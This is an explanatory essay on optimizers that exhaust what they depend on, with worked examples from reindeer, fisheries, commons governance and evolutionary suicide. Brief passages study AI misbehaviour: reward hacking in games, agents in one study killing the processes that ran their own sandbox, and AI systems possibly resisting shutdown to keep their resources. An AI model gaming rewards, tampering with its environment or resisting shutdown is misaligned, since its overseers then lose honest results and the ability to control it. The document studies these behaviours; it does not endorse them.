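# Self-Undermining Optimization: Agents That Exhaust What They Depend On

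## What self-undermining optimization is and how it comes about

Self-undermining optimization means pursuing a goal in a way that damages what the pursuit depends on. A herd can strip the pasture that feeds it, and an AI agent can crash the sandbox (an isolated computer environment) where it earns its score. Researchers in ecology, resource economics, evolutionary biology and AI have all described such cases, mostly under different names.

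Twenty-nine yearling reindeer arrived on St. Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, in 1944. The herd reached 6,000 by the summer of 1963, but three years later only 42 animals remained. Klein and Shulski (2009) report in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* that by 2005 the island's lichen, a food of the herd, had regrown to only 12 percent of the amount on a neighbouring island that the reindeer never reached. They attribute part of the delay to a warmer, drier climate. It is less clear whether hunger killed the herd. Miller, Barry and Calvert argue in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* that the weather of a single winter caused the crash. They point out that calf numbers stayed high right up to the crash, whereas a food shortage would have thinned the herd over several years. They accept that heavy use of the lichen was hurting the herd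 or soon would have.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents and found that some killed processes that kept their own sandbox running, which ended the agents' sessions. This damage is smaller than the loss of the lichen, which nobody can undo, and easier to repair because a trainer can retry a lost session.

### Optimizers and their support systems

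An optimizer is any process that pushes a quantity up. A fishing company does this by planning, while natural selection does it without a plan, because variants that leave more offspring become more common. Training an AI system resembles selection in that it strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward. An optimizer's support system is whatever it needs to keep operating. Herders need pasture, a pathogen needs hosts, and an AI system needs hardware, electricity, data and human maintainers.

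Optimization is self-undermining when it degrades the optimizer's support system enough to reduce or end the optimizer's later success. Ordinary use does not qualify, since grass that cattle eat in summer can grow back by spring. Neither does damage that falls only on others, such as when a factory pollutes a river it never draws from. Whether optimization is self-undermining also depends on whose success is being considered. A crashed sandbox ends one agent's session but may barely affect a training process that runs many thousands of sessions.

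Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, distinguish a "component" tragedy, in which competition shrinks a shared resource but the group survives, from a "collapsing" tragedy, in which the resource disappears, along with the group if the resource was essential. Selfish reproduction in bee colonies can lead to either. In *Melipona* bees, too many individuals become queens, and the colony carries on with a depleted workforce. In the Cape honey bee, workers stop helping and reproduce for themselves until the colony collapses. Rankin and colleagues point out that collapses are harder to study because they tend to remove what a biologist would have observed. Restraint is therefore probably less common than the known cases suggest.

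### A renewable resource in numbers

The standard model of a renewable resource makes the boundary between degrading and destroying exact. Let x be the size of the stock, say tonnes of fish, and let K be the largest stock the environment can carry. The stock then grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K),

where r is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded population. Growth is low when there are few fish to breed, and low again when the water is nearly full. It peaks where the derivative r(1 − 2x/K) equals zero, which is at x = K/2, and the growth at that point is rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest per period that the stock can replace indefinitely. *myPhysmatics* (2025) derives the same limit in scaled units, with r and K both equal to one, as a critical quota of 1/4. The curve is not peculiar to fish: Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining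 the Energy Commons*, use it for a simulated energy reserve that several electricity users share.

Suppose K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.5 per year. The maximum sustainable yield is then 0.5 × 1,000 / 4 = 125 tonnes a year, at a stock of 500 tonnes. Compare a fleet that takes 120 tonnes every year with one that takes 130.

| Stock (tonnes) | Natural growth per year | Net change at a harvest of 120 | Net change at a harvest of 130 |
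|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −120 | −130 |
| 600 | 120 | 0 | −10 |
| 500 | 125 | +5 | −5 |
| 400 | 120 | 0 | −10 |
| 300 | 105 | −15 | −25 |
| 100 | 45 | −75 | −85 |

With a catch quota of 120 tonnes a year, a previously unfished stock declines to 600 tonnes and stays there. If a bad year reduces it to 500 tonnes, it recovers. But if it falls below 400 tonnes, the same quota that was safe for decades wipes it out.

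A harvest of 130 tonnes a year is only 4 percent above the sustainable maximum, but it exceeds growth at every stock size, so the stock slowly falls to zero. If growth and harvest are treated as continuous, the stock takes about 12 years to fall from 1,000 tonnes to 600, another 31 to reach 400, and about 12 more to disappear. The fleet lands its full 130 tonnes in each of those 55 years, so a manager who watches only the catch sees nothing wrong until the fish are gone. A manager who reacts late needs a much deeper cut. At 300 tonnes, the quota has to drop below 105 to stop the decline. Over its lifetime, the fleet lands about 550 tonnes more than a fleet taking 120 tonnes a year would over the same period, but the fleet taking 120 can keep fishing and makes up the difference within five years of the collapse.

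How the harvest is set matters as much as its size. If the fleet removes a fixed fraction of the stock each year instead of a fixed tonnage, its catch shrinks as the stock does. In the same example, a rate of 25 percent a year yields the maximum catch of 125 tonnes. A rate of 30 percent leaves a stock of 400 tonnes and a catch of 120, and a rate of 40 percent leaves a stock of 200 and a catch of 80. The extra fishing reduces the catch, but it destroys the stock only if the rate reaches the growth rate r, 50 percent a year. An optimizer is therefore more dangerous if its demands do not fall as the system it depends on weakens.

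### Four causes

One reason people might take 130 tonnes is rivalry between users. In the biologist Garrett Hardin's account, which Rankin and colleagues retell, herders graze cattle on common land. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while all the herders share the loss of forage. With ten equal herds, the one who adds the animal bears about a tenth of the damage. Each herder can foresee the ruin of the pasture and still gain by adding another animal. Changing the incentives or who makes the decisions helps. Hardin favoured private ownership or state control, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring and graduated sanctions.

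Impatience can deplete a resource even without competition. A fishery's sole owner may prefer to sell every fish now if the value they place on future catches falls faster than the fish can multiply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how four self-interested electricity users would draw on a common reserve when demand exceeded its peak replenishment. With a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that service one round later counts for 95 percent as much as service now, the users kept the reserve at or above its most productive level. At 0.90, they drew it down to an average of 36 to 58 percent below that level, depending on how scarce energy was. Rivalry alone did not deplete the reserve, since the users were rivals in both cases and drew it down only when they were slightly less patient.

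Ignorance of how a resource responds to use can lead people to over-exploit it even without rivals or impatience. Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to manage a simulated fish stock one at a time, each with exclusive rights to it. On average, they built 60 percent too much fishing capacity and pushed the stock 15 percent below its best level. They obviously knew that they depended on the fish, but they misjudged how the stock would respond to what they did. In a related experiment, reported in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes had 48 subjects set reindeer quotas for a district with badly overgrazed lichen, and all 48 erred towards over-exploitation. Giving subjects exact figures for lichen regrowth raised the average present value of income from 175 million to 509 million kroner, which was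 still only 43 percent of what was attainable. Explaining how lichen grows, without the figures, had no significant effect, so information evidently has to take a form that people can use to make decisions.

Natural selection has no foresight, and there is no one to inform or persuade. It favours a variant that reproduces faster today even if its spread will ruin the population later, since no step in the process compares the present with the future. A virus that exploits its host bacteria more aggressively can displace a gentler strain and then run short of bacteria. Restraint can still evolve, but only if selection itself favours it. Rankin and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. When relatives live together, they are harmed by one another's overuse, so selection can favour moderation. Worker bees and ants limit one another's reproduction by eating eggs that other workers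 lay. Sometimes extra resources bring less and less benefit, so the advantage of taking more fades before the resource runs out.

Because the causes differ, a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Exclusive rights would have ended the herders' race, but Moxnes's subjects overfished despite having them. A remedy can also backfire when causes combine. Publicizing a species' decline should reduce ignorance, but Rankin and colleagues note that endangered species fetch higher prices when people perceive them as rarer, which gives rival hunters a stronger reason to take the last ones.

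### Proxies and reward hacking

AI systems usually optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. Designers often have little choice. In the computer game NetHack, the real objective is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface, but success is so rare that rewarding it alone gives a learning agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore reward the game score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of descending. Proxies also fail outside AI. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that whenever incentives or selection rest on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal,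 though it often fails only partially.

Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines it similarly, as high reward without completion of the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a formal definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as a bug that lets an agent skip the challenge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling the different mechanisms into one rate. For instance, tampering with the environment in which a program runs differs from neglecting an unmeasured quality. Of these mechanisms, tampering comes closest to an attack on the agent's own support system.

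Reward hacking need not be self-undermining, however, and some of the best-known examples leave the source of reward intact. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the race but circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. In a benchmark based on the game StarCraft II, agents that earned reward for damage let enemy shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. In both cases, the source of reward was renewable, and the agents timed their actions to its renewal. Moxnes's subjects, by contrast, undermined themselves without any reward hacking.

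The two can also coincide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that collects reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A poor proxy can't be the only cause, since a drone with a dead battery earns no coverage reward either. Perhaps the scoring period ends before the battery runs out, which has the same effect as impatience, or perhaps the battery never went flat during training.

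### The question about AI

An AI system could pursue almost any proxy more easily if its hardware, power, data and human maintainers stayed available. If the system tries to keep them available for this reason, it has an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. It may then defend its resources against people who want to switch it off. Zarov and colleagues raise this concern about their own training method. They write that teams of agents that perform better as they grow may have an incentive to seize resources, and that long-horizon objectives may strengthen the incentive to survive, which could produce collectives that are hard to shut down.

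A system that does not protect what it needs poses a different danger. It may be easier to stop, but it may also wreck a power supply, a body of data or a workforce that people depend on too, and it may fail too late to limit the harm. Greater capability does not determine which of these dangers to expect. A more capable system should know more about what it depends on, but how far ahead it looks still depends on how people trained it, and it may still compete with others for the same resources.

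## Overgrazing and overfishing

Economists have modelled fisheries with many rival fleets and with a single owner, so fishing is a good case for separating the effects of rivalry from those of impatience.

### Open access

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no rent, meaning income left over after paying for the labour and equipment used in the harvest. A landowner can collect rent from a field by limiting who farms it. Under open access, where a commons has no owner and no rules, anyone who sees a profit can send out another boat, and people keep adding boats until the profit is gone.

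Suppose the fish stock from the earlier example, with K at 1,000 tonnes and r at 0.5 per year, is fished by boats that each catch 1 percent of it a year and cost $2,000 a year to run. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne. Twenty boats hold the stock at 600 tonnes and land 120 tonnes a year. Each boat earns $6,000 a year and keeps $4,000 after running costs, and no other fleet size gives a higher total profit.

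A twenty-first boat lowers the stock to 580 tonnes. Its owner makes $3,800 a year, but each of the other twenty earns $200 less, or $4,000 less in all. The fleet as a whole is worse off, yet the newcomer still profits by joining. Boats keep arriving until there are 40. By then the stock is down to 200 tonnes, and every boat earns exactly what it costs to run. The yearly catch is 80 tonnes, a third less than 20 boats caught. Economists call this point the bionomic equilibrium, and *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) describes it as a worldwide benchmark of mismanagement.

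The fish survive, however, because below 200 tonnes they are so sparse that boats lose money and leave. If the price of fish doubles, or better gear halves the cost of catching them, the stock settles at 100 tonnes instead of 200.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) made the same argument about herders on a shared pasture, but without working through an example. Suppose ten herders keep ten animals each, and each animal is worth $200 minus $1 for every animal on the pasture, because crowded animals are thinner. The 100 animals are then worth $100 each, so each herder owns $1,000 worth of cattle. No other number of animals would give the ten herders a higher combined value.

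Now one herder adds an animal. Each of the 101 animals is worth $99, so the existing 100 have lost $100 in total. The herder bears $10 of that loss but gains an animal worth $99, and comes out $89 ahead. The other nine herders lose $90 between them. If all ten add an animal, there are 110 animals worth $90 each, and every herder has $990 instead of $1,000. A herder who then removed the extra animal alone would be worse off. Herders still gain by adding animals until the pasture holds about 182, worth $18 each. The average herder then owns about $330 worth of cattle.

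So the herds stop growing when the animals are many and nearly worthless, rather than growing "without limit", as Hardin wrote. This is close to what people saw on real commons. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* quotes the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd, who asked in 1832, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" The example leaves out lasting damage to the grass. If heavy grazing also slows regrowth, the herders lose more, and the loss continues after they reduce their herds.

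Where people cannot fence off a resource, Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In this example, a $90 charge on the extra animal would be enough to deter the herder, who gains only $89 from it. Karpoff (2021) objects that Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited carrying capacity, and so leaned towards coercive regulation. Karpoff adds that Gordon and others had already explained the problem in terms of property rights. On that view, the pasture needs an owner, which could be someone else or the ten herders together.

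### A single owner can do it too

An owner with no rivals bears all of the damage from overfishing, and for some years economists thought this was enough to prevent it. In 1962 Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a private sole owner would never push a fish stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. The mathematician Colin Clark disputed this in 1971. Munro and Sumaila recount that Clark showed in two 1973 articles that a rational owner could, under some conditions, drive a stock to the brink of extinction.

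The simplest version of the result assumes that fishing costs nothing and that the price of fish, p, never changes. Suppose the owner considers catching one more tonne and leaving the stock one tonne smaller from then on. The tonne brings in p today. In exchange, the stock's yearly growth falls by F′(x), the slope of the growth curve, so the owner gives up fish worth F′(x)p every year. At a discount rate δ, an endless income of F′(x)p a year is worth F′(x)p/δ today. Catching the extra tonne therefore pays as long as F′(x) is below δ, and the best stock is the one at which

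F′(x) = δ.

The price has cancelled out. For logistic growth F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), and solving for x gives

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

An owner who does not discount future income keeps the stock at K/2, where the sustainable yield is highest. Any positive discount rate makes the optimal stock smaller. For a slow-growing species with r at 10 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent gives x* = K/4. At a discount rate of 10 percent, x* is zero and the owner does best by selling every fish. The stock's percentage growth rate gets close to r only when the stock is almost gone, so money in a bank account that earns at least r always grows faster than the fish would.

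We can check this by comparing incomes. If K is 1,000 tonnes, an owner who sells the entire unfished stock and invests the proceeds at 10 percent receives the value of 100 tonnes a year forever. An owner who keeps 250 tonnes receives the value of 75 tonnes a year from investing the proceeds of the other 750, and catches 18.75 tonnes a year from the remaining stock. The total is 93.75 tonnes' worth a year, so selling everything is better. At 5 percent, keeping 250 tonnes is better, because it brings in 56.25 tonnes' worth a year, compared with 50 from selling everything.

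The outcome depends on the size of δ relative to r. At the faster growth rate of 50 percent used earlier, an owner who discounts at 5 percent keeps 450 tonnes, close to the 500 that maximize the catch. Clark's example was the blue whale, whose population grows slowly compared with money invested elsewhere.

This owner may not be undermining anything. The fishery ends, but the owner is richer than if it had continued, because the money has moved into other assets. Liquidation is self-undermining only for someone who cannot invest the gains elsewhere, such as a herder who can live only off the pasture. That herder has no bank rate to compare with the growth of the grass, but would still strip the pasture if they preferred present consumption to future consumption strongly enough.

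### When fish become harder to catch

Fishing does cost something, and in Gordon's model it costs more per tonne as the stock shrinks. A fish left in the water then pays its owner twice, by breeding and by making the other fish cheaper to catch. The rule becomes

F′(x) + [−c′(x)F(x)]/(p − c(x)) = δ,

where c(x) is the cost of catching a tonne when the stock is x. The second term is the saving in costs, and economists call it the marginal stock effect. The table compares the two rules for r = 10 percent and K = 1,000 tonnes. Its last column assumes, as in the example of the boats, that fishing loses money below 200 tonnes.

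| Discount rate | Best stock if fishing is free (tonnes) | Yearly catch at that stock (tonnes) | Best stock if costs rise as fish thin out (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 25 | 600 |
| 2% | 400 | 24 | 537 |
| 5% | 250 | 18.75 | 459 |
| 8% | 100 | 9 | 400 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 370 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 290 |

With costs of this kind, an owner who discounts at 10 percent keeps 370 tonnes instead of none. As the discount rate rises further, the best stock falls toward 200 tonnes but never below it. The economist Anthony Scott had described this limit without equations in 1955. He argued that a sole owner who cares only about the current season goes directly to the bionomic equilibrium, the same stock level that unlimited competition produces.

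Economists have disagreed for decades about how much rising harvest costs protect a species. Sinn (1982) took a model in which slow-growing species die out under optimal harvesting, added Gordon's assumption about harvesting, and found that even a species with very low growth potential should survive. But costs do not always rise. Small fish that swim in dense schools are nearly as easy to find when few are left, so the marginal stock effect almost vanishes. Even where costs do rise, they may not prevent extinction if the last fish still sells at a profit. In that case, by Clark's condition, extinction is optimal whenever δ exceeds 2r, because cheaper fishing can add at most another r to the return on leaving fish in the water.

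In 2007 Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science*, with data from real fisheries, that the most profitable stock lies above the level of maximum sustainable yield and that extinction is no threat even at high discount rates. Clark and colleagues replied, and the exchange came down to two exponents. Write the catch as qE^α x^β, where E is fishing effort and q is a constant. If α + β is greater than 1, the cost per tonne rises without limit as the stock vanishes, and no discount rate makes extinction optimal. If the sum is 1 or less, some combinations of price, cost and discount rate do. For one of the fisheries in their paper, Grafton and colleagues had estimated a sum of exactly 1. Munro and Sumaila, writing in 2015, called the debate ongoing. (Munro had worked with Clark on the original theory.)

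They also give two reasons why a government might keep more fish than a private owner would. The government's discount rate is probably lower, and it can count the value people place on a species' existence, which brings a private owner little income. If a public manager gives that value enough weight, it preserves the stock even when harvest costs do not depend on the size of the stock.

### St Matthew Island

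The Geophysical Institute's *When Reindeer Paradise Turned to Purgatory* recounts that the US Coast Guard released reindeer on St Matthew Island in 1944 as an emergency food supply for the men at a navigation station, and soon withdrew the men. The island had no large predators. Nobody owned the lichen, and the reindeer did not weigh present against future grazing.

The biologist David Klein visited St. Matthew Island in 1957, 1963 and 1966. *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1968) reports that the reindeer were in superb condition in 1957, with females 24 to 53 percent heavier than those in domestic herds. By 1963 there were 47 reindeer per square mile. The average weight of adult females had fallen by 38 percent and that of adult males by 43 percent, though only to the weight of domestic animals. Lichen was no longer a significant part of their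 winter diet. *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1987) reports that lichen cover in the measured plots fell from 74 percent of the ground in 1957 to 13 percent in 1963.

According to Klein, this happened so quickly because the lichen had accumulated over many ungrazed years, while its annual growth could replace only a fraction of what the herd ate. The accumulated lichen let the herd become far bigger than the yearly growth could have fed.

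The reindeer certainly starved. Klein found that the leg bones of the dead animals were hollow, without the marrow fat that remains for years in animals that die well fed. Klein disagrees with Miller and colleagues about whether the missing lichen contributed much to the starvation. The winter of 1963–64 brought the deepest snow in 20 years of records at the two nearest weather stations, and Klein attributed the deaths to the combined effect of the food supply and the weather. Klein's evidence for the role of food included a fall in births, from 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963. Miller and colleagues traced the figure of 75 to a small sample that Klein had earlier rejected as biased. The better count for 1957 is also 60, so the birth rate did not fall.

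They add that Peary caribou in the Canadian Arctic have crashed at far lower densities. On Bathurst Island, 83 percent of the animals disappeared in the winter of 1996–97, from a starting density of 0.03 per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St Matthew. I don't think this proves that the lichen was irrelevant. The caribou show that snow can kill a sparse population, but not that a well-fed herd on St Matthew would have fared as badly.

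The reindeer herd never recovered from the crash. Of the 42 survivors, 41 were female and the only male was apparently infertile. The last reindeer is believed to have died in 1982.

### Dry pastures

Ecologists who work on dry rangelands raise a similar objection to Hardin's pasture. They argue that where rain is scarce and erratic, the amount of grass depends mainly on rainfall and only weakly on how many animals grazed there the year before. Drought kills animals before the herds are large enough to ruin the land. Suppose a herd grows by 10 percent a year and loses half its animals to a drought every fifth year. Five years of growth multiply it by 1.61 and the drought halves the result, so the herd ends each cycle about a fifth smaller than it began. Such herders may be poor, but overgrazing is not the reason, and limiting herd size would do little for them.

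Hardin's argument is compatible with this objection. He grants that an open pasture may work for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds below what the land can support. Drought can do the same. The objection is weaker where wells and bought fodder keep animals alive through dry years, because herds can then grow until grazing does limit the grass.

### Newfoundland cod

Weather also complicates the best-known fishery collapse, that of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, which once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, declined through the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s. The stock then collapsed, and the government imposed a moratorium in 1992. The moratorium eliminated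 30,000 jobs, according to the news site Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes the wider collapse of the region's marine ecosystems to a combination of extreme cold and overfishing. From the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing usually killed more adult cod than natural causes did. In the early 1990s, the estimated natural death rate rose from about a third of adults a year to more than nine in ten. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. However, *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, 1997) studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993 and found that a shortage of young fish, which people had blamed on the environment, did not explain the collapses.

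Goodlede reports a catch limit of 266,000 tonnes for 1988, four years before the moratorium, so the fishery was not open access at the end. A limit stops boats from racing each other to the last fish, but it protects the stock only if it is set low enough, and a limit that was safe in good years can deplete the stock when the water turns cold and the food disappears. Ignorance of the safe limit is therefore at least as plausible a cause of the collapse as competition between boats.

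Closing the fishery was consistent with the simplest form of Clark's theory, in which an owner whose stock is below the best level should catch nothing until it recovers. But the cod recovered slowly. Without fishing, the logistic stock in the earlier example, with r at 0.5, would grow from 5 to 50 percent of K in about six years. The cod moratorium lasted 32 years, even though fishing has killed less than 5 percent of adult cod a year since 2004. From 2017 to 2024 the stock produced almost no surplus growth, and its food had not returned to its old level.

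Spawning cod now weigh an estimated 542,000 tonnes in total, and the 2026 assessment places the stock in its "Healthy Zone". The stock's status has improved partly because the assessors lowered their estimate of the stock size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. They acknowledge that the change in the stock's weight alone would not support the whole improvement. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected in June when the government raised the commercial quota to 59,000 tonnes. In the official projections, the stock has a 21 percent chance of shrinking by 2029 with no fishing and a 44 percent chance with total catches of about 64,000 tonnes.

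### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, did not suffer the collapse described in the popular account, which would have been the clearest human case of self-undermining optimization. In that account, the islanders felled their forest, ran short of food and saw their population collapse in the 1600s, before any European arrived.

In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) tested whether Rapa Nui's population had collapsed, using the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. When a population shrinks severely, its descendants inherit less genetic variety, so geneticists can estimate past population sizes from the variety that remains. The team simulated different population histories and rejected a severe collapse in the 1600s.

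Genomes can be used to estimate how many islanders had children, but not how much forest remained. The genetic record would look the same whether the islanders kept their forest or lost it and found other ways to feed themselves. In the second case, they would have damaged a resource they used without losing what they needed to survive. The bare landscape alone can't show whether the lost resource was essential, so other cases known mainly from ruined landscapes should also be interpreted with caution.

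### How users sustain a commons

Hardin assumes a free-for-all, a "pasture open to all" whose herders never talk to one another. Most real users of a commons do talk, and many have rules. The economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained that their profession had confused common property, which a group owns and manages, with a free-for-all. They wrote that institutions for common property had served people well since before recorded economic history.

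Elinor Ostrom's reply to Hardin, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), drew on communities that had managed forests, pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. The conditions that they tended to share include:

- clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it
- rules that suit local conditions, and that the users can help to change
- monitoring by the users themselves or by people who answer to them
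- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that respects the users' right to organize, and, for large resources, several levels of organization

Good monitoring lets a community deter overgrazing with mild penalties. An extra animal is worth $89 to its owner. If the other herders notice one extra animal in three, a fine of $270 is enough to deter it. If they notice only one in ten, the fine has to reach $890, nearly the value of the offender's whole herd, and neighbours may be unwilling to impose it. The community also needs boundaries, because otherwise outsiders can bring in cattle to eat the grass that the ten herders leave.

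Ostrom's position is closer to Hardin's than the usual contrast suggests, since rules backed by fines are a form of mutual coercion. She disagreed with him about whether the users of a resource can impose that coercion themselves.

No single list of rules fully explains why some groups manage a shared resource successfully and others don't. In *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons*, Lansing, Chung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 20 subaks, the societies through which Balinese rice farmers share irrigation water. They also built a mathematical model of the balance between cooperators and free riders, in which cooperation can collapse and destroy the shared good that everyone depends on. The subaks fell into several regimes, each with its own pattern of responses to environmental threats. The researchers conclude that methods for comparing cases must account for these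 differences and for shifts between regimes. A rule that sustains cooperation in one subak may therefore be less effective in a neighbouring one. The survey covers only subaks that still exist, so it is better evidence of how cooperation survives than of what destroys it.

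## Populations that evolve or grow themselves to extinction

Rice farmers can agree on a water schedule, but other organisms have only the restraint that natural selection favours, and sometimes it favours none. Evolutionary suicide occurs when natural selection within a viable population drives the whole population extinct, even without an external cause such as a drought or a new predator.

### From a better mutant to a tipping point

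Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, model a consumer that eats a living resource, as a grazer eats plants. Let N be the density of the resource, C the density of consumers, and s the intensity with which each consumer harvests. With the numbers they chose, the two densities change at the rates

dN/dt = N(18N/(1 + N) − 1 − 8N) − sNC

dC/dt = 0.9sNC − 0.1C − 6C².

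The term in brackets is the resource's births minus its deaths, and sNC is the amount the consumers eat. Consumers turn food into offspring with an efficiency of 0.9. They die at a basic rate of 0.1, and competition among them causes additional deaths that increase with crowding.

Without consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1. If it falls below 0.125, it dies out even without consumers, because a sparse population produces too few offspring. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, and it occurs in animals that struggle to find mates. The fish stock in the earlier examples had no Allee effect, so it could recover from any size once fishing stopped.

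Suppose every consumer harvests at intensity 3. The resource then settles at 0.67 and the consumers at 0.29, with births and deaths in balance. A mutant that harvests at 3.1 has the same food supply and competitors as the others but eats slightly more. Its numbers grow at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.67, or about 6 percent per unit of time, while the others only replace themselves. The mutant takes over, the resource declines, and a mutant that harvests at 3.2 now has the advantage. This continues for as long as any resource is left to harvest.

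| Harvesting intensity | Resource at the stable equilibrium | Consumers at the stable equilibrium | Resource at the unstable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 5 | none | none | none |

Harder harvesting supports more consumers up to an intensity of about 3. Beyond that it supports fewer, but selection continues to favor it. At an intensity of 4.283, the stable and unstable equilibria meet and vanish. At that point the resource is still at 29 percent of its unharvested density, and the consumers are 40 percent below their peak. If one more mutant that harvests harder spreads, both species go extinct.

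The mathematician Gyllenberg draws this as a graph with the evolving trait on the horizontal axis and population size on the vertical. A curve of stable population sizes runs above a curve of unstable ones, and the two meet at a tip. Extinction, the line at zero, is also stable. Selection moves the population along the upper curve to the tip, where mutants with trait values just beyond it still do better than the residents. Past the tip, no population size above zero is stable, so the population falls to zero as the mutants take over. The population is also at risk before it reaches the tip, because the gap between the curves narrows and a smaller accident can push it below the unstable curve, where it declines to extinction.

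Theorists have proved that evolutionary suicide requires a sudden drop of this kind. If harder harvesting instead shrank the consumer population smoothly to nothing at some limit, there would be hardly any consumers near that limit, and the habitat would be almost untouched. A mutant that harvested beyond the limit could not, by definition, survive even in an untouched habitat. It therefore could not spread, and selection would stop short of extinction. Gyllenberg concludes that a species that disappears by gradually becoming rarer is dying out for some reason other than evolutionary suicide.

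### Extinction while selection maximizes something

For years, theorists explained evolutionary suicide as a conflict between the individual and the group, like the one on Hardin's pasture. Populations under "optimizing" selection, which reliably maximizes a single measure of fitness, seemed safe from it. When several consumers live on one resource, for instance, the winner may be the type that can survive on the least of it. Because that type copes best with the worst conditions, it seemed unlikely to die out. Gyllenberg and Parvinen had also proved in 2001 that two equilibria cannot collide under optimizing selection, which ruled out the route to extinction in the table.

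Parvinen and Dieckmann found another route. Their simplest example has one species and no separate resource. If x is the population in one generation, the next generation is

s x² e^(−x).

Each individual leaves s x e^(−x) offspring at population density x, so it leaves few when the population is either sparse or crowded. The evolving trait is s, the growth rate. A type whose s is 1 percent higher leaves 1 percent more offspring than the others at every density, whether it is rare or common. Selection therefore increases s, even though there is no advantage in cheating while others cooperate.

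A larger s also produces bigger booms, which lead to deeper crashes. The largest generation the formula can produce is 4s/e², or about 0.54s, from a parent population of 2. The table compares the size of the generation after that boom with the smallest population that can still replace itself.

| Growth rate s | Largest possible generation | Generation after it | Smallest generation that replaces itself |
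|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.41 | 1.31 | 0.112 |
| 15 | 8.12 | 0.294 | 0.072 |
| 19.63 | 10.63 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 10.83 | 0.047 | 0.053 |

At a growth rate of 20, the crash leaves the population too small to recover. It falls from 10.83 to 0.047, then to 0.041, 0.033, 0.021 and 0.009, and soon dies out. The threshold growth rate is about 19.632. Above it, a population may fluctuate for a long time, but eventually a boom is large enough to cause a crash it can't survive. An equilibrium still exists at 4.5, where the population would replace itself forever, but any small departure from it grows.

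The harvesting model behaves similarly if the consumers no longer harm one another directly, which makes selection optimizing there too. By the model's equations, the populations are steady up to an intensity of 0.222 and cycle beyond it. At 0.2238, less than 1 percent higher, the cycle's low point reaches the density from which the resource cannot recover. Parvinen and Dieckmann explain that the most efficient consumer displaces all the others and may be too efficient for its food to survive. Consumers in this version still compete for food, so the single-species model is better evidence that extinction does not require a trait that benefits its carriers only by harming others.

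When a population goes extinct because two equilibria collide, its numbers decline first, and a wildlife manager might notice. Extinction caused by fluctuations may come without a steady decline, and the warning sign is that the swings grow or change their rhythm.

Neither model gives the trait a drawback for the individual that carries it. If harvesting harder used up enough energy, or faster growth shortened life, selection would stop increasing the trait at some intermediate value, possibly well before the threshold. Parvinen and Dieckmann consider such drawbacks the simplest natural protection against evolutionary suicide. So their result shows that optimization alone does not protect a population, but not how often real populations are at risk.

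### Cheating bacteria

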